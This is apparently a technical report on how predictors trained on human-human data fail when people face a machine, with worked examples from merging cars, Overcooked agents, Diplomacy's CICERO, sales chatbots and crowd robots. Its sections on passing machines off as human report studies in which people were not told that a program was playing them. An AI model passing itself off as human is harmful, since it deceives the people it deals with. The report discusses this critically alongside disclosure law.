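The threshold depends on the stakes. If a failed attempt lost 20 points instead of 5, the planner would pull out only when the predicted chance of being let in was above about 95%, and the error in the first row would do no harm. But the car would also wait for many drivers who would have let it in.

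Retraining corrects the forecast more easily when the planner pulls out too often than when it waits too often, because pulling out produces records of drivers who didn't yield. When the car waits, it gets no record of whether the other driver would have yielded, so a pessimistic forecast can persist indefinitely.

### Why planners select overestimates

A planner that picks the option with the best forecast tends to pick one that the predictor overrates. Suppose that drivers yield 80% of the time at every gap, and that pulling out therefore loses 0.2 points on average. The predictor randomly forecasts 90% for half of the gaps and 70% for the other half, so it is right on average. A planner that considers a single gap pulls out half the time. A planner that chooses among ten gaps will find at least one 90% forecast in 99.9% of cases, so it nearly always pulls out. Its predicted gain is 0.4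 points, but it loses 0.2 on average.

Robotics researchers call this model exploitation. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes it as a search over actions that finds where a model is "erroneously optimistic". Suggested remedies include training on a broad range of actions, keeping the planner close to situations in the data, and collecting new data wherever the planner exploits an error.

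A planner also creates situations that the records lack. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the further the planner's behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour, the more likely the model is to be wrong. For example, a planner searching for the fastest merge may choose a manoeuvre that no human driver would try.

Many predictors don't estimate how others would respond to the planner's action, or as *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) puts it, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most existing models forecast from past movements alone, without using the automated car's planned action. On the ramp, such a model would give the same probability that the other driver yields whether the automated car was about to pull out or wait.

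Adding the car's intended action as an input helps, but it can introduce another error because the records may omit the reasons human drivers acted as they did. Suppose that 70% of approaching drivers would yield to anyone who pulled out. Human drivers on the ramp can often identify them, perhaps by a wave or a slight slowing, and pull out nearly four times as often in front of them. About 90% of the recorded attempts then succeed. A model trained without those signals learns to predict a 90% chance of success, and the planner pulls out in front of willing and unwilling drivers alike. The car loses 0.8 points per attempt on average, even though drivers treat it as they would a person.

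### Training an agent against a copied human

Carroll and colleagues ran the first clear test of whether a predictor fitted to human-human play helps a machine that acts on its predictions. They expected wrong predictions to matter more in cooperative games than in competitive ones, because an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does even better when the opponent makes a mistake, while an agent that relies on a perfect partner can fail badly when the partner makes one. In their example, the agent makes a move that would earn 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but it earns only 1 because the partner doesn't.

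Researchers divided human-human games of *Overcooked* into two halves and fitted a model to each. The first model was the training partner for an agent that learned by trial and error to deliver as much soup as possible. The second stood in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests. Agents trained with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, did very well together but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the first model did considerably better with the stand-in, though not as well as an agent trained with the stand-in itself.

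A planning algorithm was more fragile. It worked well when it had the exact model of its partner, but when it planned with one copied human and played with the other, the two often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. Both models came from the same kind of human-human play, so a fairly small mismatch was enough to ruin the plan. (To save computation, Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from the agents' choices, which made the loops harder to escape.)

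Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the copied human scored higher than both self-trained types in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant when the researchers excluded 41 games in which people had not cooperated. With those games included, its advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.06$). The excluded games matter because people may also not cooperate with a deployed machine.

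Carroll and colleagues measured how well the copied human predicted these participants, who knew their partner was an AI, but did not report how well it predicted held-out human-human play. They write that it predicted real people much worse than it predicted the simulated stand-in. That drop could come from the change of partner, from differences between real people and any copied model, or both. The experiment therefore shows that a flawed predictor can still improve an agent's actions, but not how much accuracy the predictor lost when people faced a machine.

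Real people also adapted, which the copied human could not do. In the smallest kitchen, the self-trained agents insisted on one route to deliver soup even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the self-trained agents fell less far behind with real people than in simulation. Their own agent could not learn to take advantage of a partner's adaptation, because its training partner never adapted. They suggest collecting new games between people and the current agent and refitting the human model to them. (Developers have also combined planning with models of human play in the negotiation game Diplomacy.)

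### Training against many partners

Later researchers replaced the single copied human with many different partners, so that an agent could not rely on one partner's quirks. In fictitious co-play, a popular version of this approach, developers train several programs by self-play and save copies at early, middle and late stages. The copies differ in habits and skill, and training them requires no human data.

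Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, went further by generating new partners. Their neural network learns to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers, and varying those numbers produces players who were not in the data. The network can learn from games between programs, between people, or both. In the test, 80 people played one-minute games with nine types of agent in random order. These are the average scores for seven of them:

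| Agent's training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play programs | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from those programs | 58 | 65 |
| Programs trained to differ from one another | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from those programs | 81 | 88 |
| A copied human | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human games | 60 | 78 |
| Partners generated from varied programs, then adjusted towards human games | 91 | 93 |

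The last method scored highest in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues report in the text that it beat the strongest competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the scores in their table give margins of about 20% and 9%. The 9% margin was over the copied human in the more complicated kitchen, where players can choose between onion and tomato soup. That margin could easily be chance ($p = 0.43$), so a modest number of human-human games remained useful in that kitchen.

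Liang and colleagues also found a case of model exploitation. They trained an agent with a model that imitates human players. It scored about as well as their best method when both played with a second such model, but 38 points less when both played with real people in Counter Circuit. They think the agent had learned to exploit weaknesses that these models share, so they relied on real players to compare methods trained on human data. Developers who test an agent only on a model resembling its training partner could miss this problem.

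Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Carroll and colleagues had speculated that self-play across many kitchens might produce habits that suit people better, and Jha and colleagues later found that it did. Zhang and colleagues trained a population of programs in randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with them. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating its partner's actions.

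Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. It earned the highest average score in both, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other agents had. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Its training used no human data, but the comparison left out the copied-human agent and the generated partners of Liang and colleagues, so it can't show that human data have become unnecessary.

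Participants in these studies could generally have known that they were playing with a machine. The questionnaires used by Liang and colleagues refer to "the agent", and the screen in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) labels the partner "AI". The rankings should therefore apply to people who know that they face a machine. But the studies had no group that believed its partner was human, so they don't show how much the label changed people's play.

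Training with varied partners may also miss some of what people do when they know their partner is a machine. A population of programs trained to deliver soup includes clumsy partners, but probably few that would block a doorway to see what happens, as some of the people in the 2019 experiment seem to have done. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a way to make simulated partners more human by restricting their perception and delaying their actions by about 140 to 190 milliseconds. Slower reactions may make a partner's timing more realistic, but they also leave out what a person believes about the machine. In a spacecraft-landing game, agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives when they played with unfamiliar programs, and a test with people is planned.

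Short games also leave people little time to adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a human study with four-minute games, which had at least four times as many steps as those in many earlier studies. The games were longer partly to compare how well agents adapt during a game. Even so, four minutes is far shorter than the weeks or months people might take to get used to a deployed machine.

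### Accuracy on records and performance in traffic

Researchers usually score traffic predictors on fixed records by displacement error, the distance between a road user's predicted and actual positions. In a closed-loop test, by contrast, the system drives, and its actions affect what happens next. *Driving is a Game* (2025) notes that better prediction has not consistently led to robust decisions in interactive traffic, and several teams have tried to find out why.

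Tran and colleagues combined eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users react to the automated car, and scored the driving on safety, speed and comfort. Displacement error on fixed records did not correlate significantly with this score for either planner. With the more sophisticated planner, the driving even tended to be better when the predictor was less accurate. Displacement error measured while the car was driving correlated much more strongly with the score.

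This is close to a pure effect of how the automated car drove. The fixed records came from the same simulator, so the other road users followed the same rules in both tests. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch to the change in the car's driving with the simpler planner and 70% with the other. Those shares overlap with other causes. With the simpler planner, letting predictors make several forecasts instead of one also removed 70% of the mismatch.

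Computing time also affected the driving. In real time, a rule that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity led to the best driving, with a score of 0.753. HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 times as long to make a forecast, scored 0.616. With the simulation slowed to a thirtieth of real time, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753.

A good planner can compensate for a mediocre predictor. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested predictors in 50 scenes in which the car's path crossed or merged with someone else's. One planner acted on the single likeliest forecast, and the other prepared different plans for several possible futures. (Some planners go further and treat a whole set of likely responses as a safety constraint.) These were the driving scores, where 1 is best:

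| Predictor | Planner using one forecast | Planner preparing for several |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recording | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Large neural network (MTR) | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| The same design with 86% fewer parameters | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple rules of motion | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Changing the planner improved the score more than replacing simple rules with a large network did. The planner that used one forecast had collisions in 12% of scenes even with perfect predictions. Small differences between predictors mean little here, since a collision rate of 2% is one scene and 8% is four.

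Bouzidi and colleagues also found that the full-sized networks' displacement errors were about 50% higher during these drives than on ordinary records from the same source. They deliberately picked difficult scenes, which probably explains much of the increase. The other road users followed their recorded movements and could not react to the car, so this experiment captures even less of the interaction than Tran and colleagues' experiment does.

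In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared how closely a system's planned path for its own car matched a human driver's with how well the system drove in a reactive simulator. Across seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36, which was not significant (the seven pairs of figures they list give about −0.14). With so few systems, the test could easily miss a strong relationship.

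Records can still be useful if the score measures the right things. Across eight systems, a score that combined collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. The system with the best collision score came fifth in the closed-loop test because it drove too cautiously and lost points for slowness. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo showing that, within one family of models, lower error on records is associated with fewer closed-loop failures. Accuracy therefore seems to help when the rest of the system stays the same, but it is a poor guide for choosing between different designs.

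*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) reports an experiment in which a self-balancing robot crossed a small lab while real people walked around it. The robot planned its path using predictions from either a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians or a rule that assumes people keep a constant velocity. When people walked naturally, the network's average prediction error was 0.26 m, compared with 0.39 m for the rule. Yet the robot was not significantly safer or faster with the network, whether people walked naturally, ignored the robot or suddenly turned back.

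The network's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because this version made 20 forecasts at a time. A version that made a single forecast did worse than the rule when people ignored the robot or turned back. With only 10 or 20 runs per predictor in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Poddar and colleagues suggest another reason: the network forecasts the robot and the people together. When the planner steers the robot off its forecast path, the forecast for the people probably no longer holds either.

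A planner trained in replayed traffic can also learn to exploit the fact that recorded drivers don't react to it. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that it may learn to wait for a gap that is guaranteed to open. When they trained a model among simulated road users that react, collisions fell by up to 27% on one dataset and 79.5% on another. They tested the model in replayed traffic, so the improvement does not show that the car negotiates better with drivers who respond to it.

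Simulated road users can react only in the ways that their designers or training data provide. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rules typically used in reactive benchmarks, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, with learned drivers that behave more like people. Both kinds of simulated driver respond to how the automated car moves, but not to whether a human or a machine is driving it. If they learned from human-human traffic to yield 90% of the time, the merging car will gain 0.4 points per attempt in the simulator. On a road where drivers recognise it as automated and yield 70% of the time, the same car will lose 0.8 points per attempt.

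## Hiding the machine, or collecting data from people who believe they face one

The merging car gains points in the simulator but loses them on the road because simulated drivers treat it as a human-driven car and real drivers don't. A developer can close this gap by hiding that a computer is driving, so that people on the road believe the same thing as the drivers in the human-human records did and the identity term disappears. If people can tell that a computer is driving, the developer needs records of people who believe they are dealing with a machine.

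### Passing the machine off as a person

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues designed their cooperation game to measure how much cooperation a program loses when people learn that it isn't human. When people believed that the program, S++, was human, they cooperated with it more than people did with real humans. Cooperation between people declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with the program stayed roughly constant. When people were told that S++ was a program, they cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated its advantage, and their cooperation did not increase as the game went on. By the end, S++ matched the human pairs only because cooperation in those pairs had fallen so far.

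The researchers also tried an honest alternative with another 190 people, telling them that their partner was a bot and that people do better if they treat the bot as a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who knew only that they faced a bot.

Hiding the machine in this game removed the effect of knowing that one's partner was a program, but the program's behavior still affected how people played. A model fitted to the human pairs would predict that cooperation declines from round to round, but with the hidden program it mostly didn't.

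Disclosure did more damage in a field experiment on sales calls, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a call from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Those customers were curt, had shorter calls, and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

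The hidden chatbot sold as well as the proficient workers, so its behavior seems to have made little difference to average sales, and nearly all of the drop comes from customers knowing that it is a chatbot. Suppose that proficient workers sell to 20% of customers (an invented figure). A model trained on their calls predicts a 20% chance of a sale, but the disclosed chatbot sells to only about 4% of customers. The prediction is five times too high, yet the Brier score improves from 0.16 on the workers' calls to 0.064 on the disclosed chatbot's, because almost everyone now refuses.

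Meta's program CICERO is the best-known machine that relied on human-human data and was mistaken for a human by the people it played. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained its language model on 40,408 online games between people, containing nearly 13 million messages.

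To forecast what another player will do, CICERO starts with $\tau(a)$, the probability that people in the records would make move $a$ in that position after that conversation. It then shifts the forecast towards moves that benefit the player. At each step of the calculation, the adjusted probability is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected value of the move to that player and $\lambda$ sets how closely the forecast sticks to the records. Suppose people in the records kept a promise 80% of the time in some position, and breaking it would gain one point. With $\lambda = 1$, the forecast that the player will keep the promise drops to 60%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it drops to 35%. Bakhtin and colleagues added this adjustment because pure imitation was brittle, partly because it picked up accidental links between what players write and how they move.

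The researchers entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players couldn't see one another's usernames during a game, and the researchers told them only afterwards that one player was a program, although the website tells its users that it takes part in AI research. CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points, when an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

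Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain that they didn't tell players about CICERO partly to see whether it could pass as human. They also expected that players who knew would try to identify it and then favour or shun it. The league games had no comparison group of players who knew about CICERO, so we can't tell whether it would have played worse or made less accurate forecasts if players had known it was a machine.

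### When people suspect

Concealment works only while people don't suspect a machine, or don't act on the suspicion. No message during CICERO's games indicated that a player thought they faced an AI. One player mentioned a suspicion in chat after a game, but the rest of the league did not detect the program. Bakhtin and colleagues think the five-minute negotiation periods helped conceal it, because people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

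People who know a machine is present may try to identify it. In an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy that has no messages, several players said they had tried to work out which player was the program so they could attack it, but they often failed.

This differs from the public goods game of Makovi and colleagues, where people told that one or two of their three partners were machines contributed as much as people in groups they thought were all human. The rules may explain the difference. In Diplomacy, a player can attack one opponent and spare another, so it helps to know which opponents are machines, whereas a contribution to a common pot benefits everyone in the group equally. In games like Diplomacy, a predictor trained on ordinary human games could fail to predict attacks on whichever player seems most robotic, even if that player is human.

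A developer also can't make people forget that they face a machine once they have found out. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine can't ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. They suggest that people would have to agree in advance to a general policy of allowing it. Legislators have mostly favored prohibiting it.

### What disclosure law allows

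In the European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act now rules out concealment for most commercial chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change the date for Article 50(1), as the law firm COBALT notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

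Providers don't have to disclose what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Customer-service chatbots do not meet that test, according to Chambers' *Same NPC, different rules*, and a computer-controlled character in a multiplayer game might not either if players could mistake it for another player. Some systems used in law enforcement are also exempt.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) settle several questions that matter for prediction, although they are not binding:

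- A company need not disclose AI-written replies if a human who is the customer's main contact properly reviews and sends them. The mere possibility of human review isn't enough.
- AI agents that book, negotiate or buy things for someone must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for.
- Researchers who build a system solely for science may hide what it is, for instance to test whether people can distinguish it from a human. If they also put the same system to another use, it must disclose.

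The Commission's examples of systems inside and outside the rule include humanoid robots and robotic pets, but not automated cars.

Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less when companies disclosed later in the call that the caller was a machine. European companies can't do this because they have to disclose it at the start.

American disclosure rules vary by state. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a common baseline requirement to tell users clearly that a chatbot isn't human if it could reasonably lead them to think it is. Maine has had such a law for consumer transactions since September 2025, but it doesn't specify when the notice must appear. DLA Piper (2026) explains that sellers in Utah must disclose their use of AI if a consumer asks, unless they have already done so, and that members of regulated professions must disclose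 it at the start of high-risk interactions.

According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), 11 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. Some of these laws require companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, to repeat the notice. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists five states that require a reminder every three hours for all users and four that require it only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Washington's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026).

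If a developer sells the same chatbot everywhere, customers' beliefs about whether they are talking to a machine will vary by place. European customers will generally have seen a notice telling them so before they type anything. Some customers in Utah may find out halfway through a chat, so the records of that chat will contain messages written both before and after they knew.

### Wizard-of-Oz studies

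Where concealment is illegal or impractical, the developer has to train the predictor on people who believe they face a machine. A Wizard-of-Oz study can supply such records before the machine exists. For a company that wants to predict what customers will ask a future chatbot, it could go like this:

1. The developers decide what the chatbot will be able to do and write rules for a human operator. The operator may look up an order, for example, but may not chat about the weather.
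2. They tell participants that they will be writing to an automated assistant and give them a task, such as changing a delivery address.
3. The hidden operator reads each message and answers within the rules, often by picking from prepared replies so that the wording and speed resemble a program's.
4. Software records each message and everything that came before it, and annotators label what the participant wanted.
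5. Afterwards, the researchers ask participants what they thought they were writing to, explain the deception, and set aside the records of those who didn't believe it.

The predictor then learns from people with the right belief. (Article 50 is no obstacle to this particular deception, since it covers AI systems that people might take for humans and not humans who pose as AI, but research ethics and privacy law still apply.)

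The flaw is that participants believe they face a machine but are responding to a person's conduct. The operator understands "my thing still hasn't come", while a real chatbot might ask three times which thing the customer means. In the earlier notation, the study estimates the loss $R(d_{\text{human}}, \text{machine}, 0)$, so it captures the identity effect but misses the conduct effect. Hiding the machine has the opposite result, because people respond to a machine's conduct while believing they face a person.

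Makovi and colleagues' public goods game, in which people stood in for the supposed machines, has the same limitation. Its records would be incomplete training data for a predictor that has to work with a real program.

Importance weighting can partly correct for an operator who misunderstands people less often than the finished chatbot will. Suppose the operator misunderstands 1 message in 100 and the chatbot will misunderstand 1 in 5. The developer can give each exchange that follows a misunderstanding a weight of 0.2/0.01 = 20 and every other exchange a weight of about 0.8. But 2,000 recorded messages include only about 20 misunderstandings, so a fifth of the total weight falls on about 20 exchanges. And if the operator never misunderstood the same person twice in a row, weighting can't correct for repeated misunderstandings, because the records contain no examples of them.

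A better approach is to have the operator make mistakes on purpose, at roughly the rate the developers expect from the machine. This records how people react to errors they blame on a machine. However, it covers only the errors the developers foresee, and a new system tends to make others.

The remaining gap may matter, since the depression estimates got worse when software controlled Ellie, the animated interviewer, in every interview. The cause is uncertain, though. Participants may also disbelieve the cover story, as some of Ellie's interviewees did.

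### Randomising the label and giving it to the predictor

If researchers assign the label at random, the people who hear "human" and the people who hear "machine" differ only by chance in everything else. The full design also varies who really acts. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues filled all four combinations, which correspond to the kinds of record a developer might have:

| Kind of record | What people believe | Who acts | Participants |
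|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | Human | Human | 170 |
| Wizard-of-Oz | Machine | Human | 180 |
| Concealed machine | Human | Machine | 160 |
| Disclosed machine | Machine | Machine | 188 |

A model trained on all four can take the label as one of its inputs. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues fitted what amounts to a small predictor of this kind, a regression for each of the first three rounds. For the second round, if it has the usual logistic form, it is

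$$\log\frac{P(\text{cooperate})}{P(\text{defect})} = c + 0.47\,h + 0.98\,m$$

where $h$ is 1 if the participant heard that the partner was human, $m$ is 1 if the partner cooperated in the first round, and $c$ is a constant. The label was worth about half as much as the partner's actual move. If a person who believes the partner is a bot would cooperate half the time, the same person would cooperate about 62% of the time with a supposed human. A model trained only on people who heard "human" would therefore be about 12 points too high for people who heard "bot".

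This equation gives the label the same effect whatever the partner did, which is too simple for some games. In the public goods game, people who had received no rewards raised their next contribution by one or two tokens whichever label they had heard. Only after two or three rewards did people with supposed machine partners cut their contributions while the others held steady. To represent that, a predictor needs a term that multiplies the label by the history:

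$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \alpha + \beta s + b\,(\gamma + \delta s)$$

Here $b$ is 1 when the person believes they face a machine, and $s$ describes the situation, such as the number of rewards. The human-human records are enough to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but estimating $\gamma$ and $\delta$ requires data from people who believed they faced a machine.

The deployed system also has to know which value of $b$ to use. That is easy for a chatbot that shows everyone a notice, and harder for a car that some drivers recognise and others don't. If a share $\pi$ of drivers have noticed, the best single forecast is a weighted average:

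$$P(y \mid s) = \pi\,P(y \mid s, \text{machine}) + (1-\pi)\,P(y \mid s, \text{human})$$

If 30% of drivers notice the machine and yield 40% of the time, and the rest yield 80% of the time, the forecast should be 68%. The formula works for a crowd in which some people notice and others don't, but it doesn't describe one person who is unsure. The players who couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had made a decision treated the other side as human instead of behaving somewhere in between.

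A company can't run the full experiment on its European customers, because it isn't allowed to tell half of them that the chatbot is a person. It could still randomise details that are legal to vary, such as whether the notice mentions that human staff are available. Researchers could test the human label in a laboratory under the scientific exemption, but volunteers playing for small sums may not react as customers do.

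### Recording people around real robots

Robots in public places make it possible to collect records under the right belief without deceiving anyone, because passers-by can usually see what they are. Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *PeRoI*, filmed a path between two office buildings and a university plaza from above, sometimes with a robot present and sometimes without. Over two weeks they collected 18,669 walking paths. They then labelled by eye whether people avoided the robot, were attracted to it or did neither:

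| Condition | Paths | Avoided the robot | Attracted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 15,461 | – | – |
| Wheeled robot with an arm, standing still | 1,090 | 27.2% | 4.4% |
| Industrial wheeled base, standing still | 837 | 34.0% | 1.6% |
| Four-legged robot, standing still | 1,021 | 26.4% | 7.8% |
| Four-legged robot, moving | 260 | 26.1% | 8.0% |

About two-thirds of people did neither. The researchers' model treats the robot as an ordinary obstacle for these people, so records from human crowds may predict them fairly well. The team's earlier model, in which people avoid a robot about four times as strongly as they avoid each other, would predict that they all move away from it. That model was also based on JRDB recordings, which by the team's later count contain only 28 paths that a robot influenced. PeRoI has 3,071, although that figure apparently includes people who walked past without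 reacting.

The new records also have gaps. Someone steered the moving robot by remote control along a fixed route, so this part of the data resembles a Wizard-of-Oz study and shows little about how people respond to a robot that plans its own path around them. It is also the smallest part, although moving robots most need a predictor. While cleaning the data, the researchers removed people who lingered or circled. Some of them may have stopped to look at the robot, in which case the table understates how much the robot attracted people.

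Adding the robot to the predictor's inputs did not necessarily improve its predictions. On PeRoI, the standard social force model misplaced people by 1.118 m on average, and adding the earlier model's robot force reduced the error only to 1.117 m. A single repelling force describes a crowd poorly when a quarter to a third of people avoid the robot, a few approach it and the rest ignore it.

A new version, which uses neural networks for each force and accounts for people walking in groups, reduced the error to 0.744 m. It also reduced the error on ETH, a collection of recordings with no robots, from 0.616 m to 0.474 m, so much of the gain probably came from modelling ordinary walking better.

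### Logs of real use, and how they age

Once a chatbot is in use, its logs record how people write when they know they face a machine, and how the chatbot actually behaves. Developers can use these logs to train a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer. They give the model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and train it to produce that message, scoring it by the probability it gave to each word. Then they have the simulator talk to a new chatbot before any customer does. The simulator should be more realistic than an ordinary language model asked to play a user, which always played polite users in the comparison described earlier.

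However, the simulator learns how people respond to the chatbot in the logs, while the developer wants to know how they will respond to its replacement. Suppose the old chatbot failed on long messages, so customers learned to write three words at a time. The simulator will do the same with a new chatbot that could handle a full paragraph. The developer may then tune the new chatbot for short messages, and real customers will find that short messages work best.

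Adding more of the same logs doesn't help, because they all record a version of the machine that is no longer running. Both the situations $d_{\text{machine}}$ and the customers' experience $t$ come from that version. The Waymo recordings have the same problem, since they contain no driving newer than 2021.

What people understand by "machine" also changes. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had previous experience with AI. Many more people have that experience now than in 2019, so a model trained on those calls might overestimate how much disclosure would reduce sales today. Models trained on the cooperation experiments might have the same problem, because most of those experiments used machine partners that couldn't hold a conversation.

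Developers can keep logs useful for longer by recording which version of the machine was running, what notice the user saw and, where privacy rules allow, how often that user had used it before. A predictor can then take the version as an input instead of a "human" or "machine" label, and learn which user habits persist after an update. Each new version still starts with no records, and repeated retraining has the limits described earlier.

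### How much new data is enough

A developer with many human-human records and a few human-machine ones has to decide how much weight to give each. Take a single forecast, the yielding rate at one kind of gap. The old records put it at $q_{\text{old}}$, the true rate for the automated car is $q$, and the developer has seen $n$ merges by the car. If the old estimate gets weight $k$ and the average of the new merges gets the rest, the expected squared error is smallest when

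$$k = \frac{q(1-q)/n}{q(1-q)/n + (q_{\text{old}} - q)^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the random error in the new average, and the squared difference at the bottom is the error from using the old rate. If the old rate is 0.8 and the true rate is 0.6, the new data should get half the weight after six merges, and the old records should get only 6% after 100. If the true rate is 0.78, the old records should still get about 80% after 100 merges, and the weights become equal only after about 430.

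The larger the identity effect, the less new data it takes before the old records stop being useful for that forecast. The developer has to estimate $q$ from the same merges, which is a good reason not to trust the first six.

A real predictor makes forecasts for thousands of situations, most of which will have few or no new records. The solution that needs the least data is to assume that the label shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every situation and estimate that one number, but even this takes hundreds of people. With 698 participants, the second-round label effect of 0.47 had a standard error of 0.16. For someone who would cooperate half the time with a supposed bot, the 95% interval for cooperation with a supposed human runs from about 54% to 69%. Halving the interval's width on the log-odds scale would take four times as many people, and learning how the label's effect varies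 between situations would take even more.

Direct evidence on mixing human-human and human-machine data is scarce. In the Alexa study, which had about 3,000 labelled utterances to the machine, first training on human-human telephone calls raised accuracy by only two percentage points. For customer chats, training on messages rewritten in several styles gave a similar gain without any human-machine records.

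When Agrawal and colleagues added PeRoI to the training data of an existing pedestrian predictor, its average error on the usual test scenes fell from 0.20 m to 0.17 m. Those scenes contain no robots, and neither do about five-sixths of PeRoI's paths. The improvement shows that more recordings of walking help, but it doesn't show how many recordings of people near robots a developer needs. To find out, researchers would have to keep the human-human data fixed, add human-machine records in steps of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and measure the error on new encounters with the machine after each step.

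## Detecting the error in use and setting safety margins

Some of the predictor's forecasts will be wrong in use, whatever mix of records a developer trains it on, and the errors will change as people get used to the machine. But after most forecasts, the deployed system can record what the person did. It can use these records to detect when people no longer behave as predicted and to set how much room to leave around them.

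### Checking calibration by type of situation

The software checks its calibration by logging each forecast with its outcome and comparing the forecast probabilities with how often drivers yield. About 100 merges are enough to tell a true rate of 60% from a forecast of 80%, as calculated earlier, but a smaller sample can give a warning. If a forecast of 80% were right, 12 or fewer of 20 drivers would yield only about 3% of the time.

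The software has to compare forecast and observed yielding rates separately for each type of situation. Suppose it forecasts that drivers will yield 40% of the time at short gaps and 80% at long ones, but they yield to the automated car 60% of the time at both. If the car merges equally often at each, the average forecast and the overall yielding rate are both 60%. A single check on all merges would show no error, although every forecast is off by 20 percentage points.

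Narrower categories catch more of these errors but contain fewer cases. A company that tests 50 categories at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if every forecast is right. The check covers only merges the car attempted, so it can miss forecasts that are too pessimistic.

This kind of monitoring needs dozens of encounters to show a company that its fleet's forecasts have gone wrong, so it can't protect a driver or pedestrian who is behaving unexpectedly now.

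### Losing confidence in the human model

A robot can react within seconds if it treats each surprising action as evidence against its model of the person. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, introduced a way to do this. Their model gives each possible action $u$ in situation $x$ a value $Q(x,u)$, which is higher for a step towards the person's destination than for a step away from it. The probability of an action is

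$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

With a large $\beta$, the model expects the person to take the best action almost every time. With $\beta = 0$, it considers every action equally likely. Cognitive scientists use $\beta$ to describe how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to describe how far the robot should trust its model. The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values and updates them after every observed action with Bayes' rule:

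$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x; \beta')\, b(\beta')}$$

Suppose there are two values and five directions in which a person can step. The high value gives a 90% chance that the person steps towards the door and 2.5% for each other direction, while the low value gives 20% to all five. The robot starts by assigning each value a probability of 50%. If the person steps sideways, the probability of the high value drops to 11%, and after a second sideways step it drops to 1.5%. The predicted chance that the next step will be towards the door falls from 55% to 28% and then 21%, so the planner now has to allow for the person going almost anywhere.

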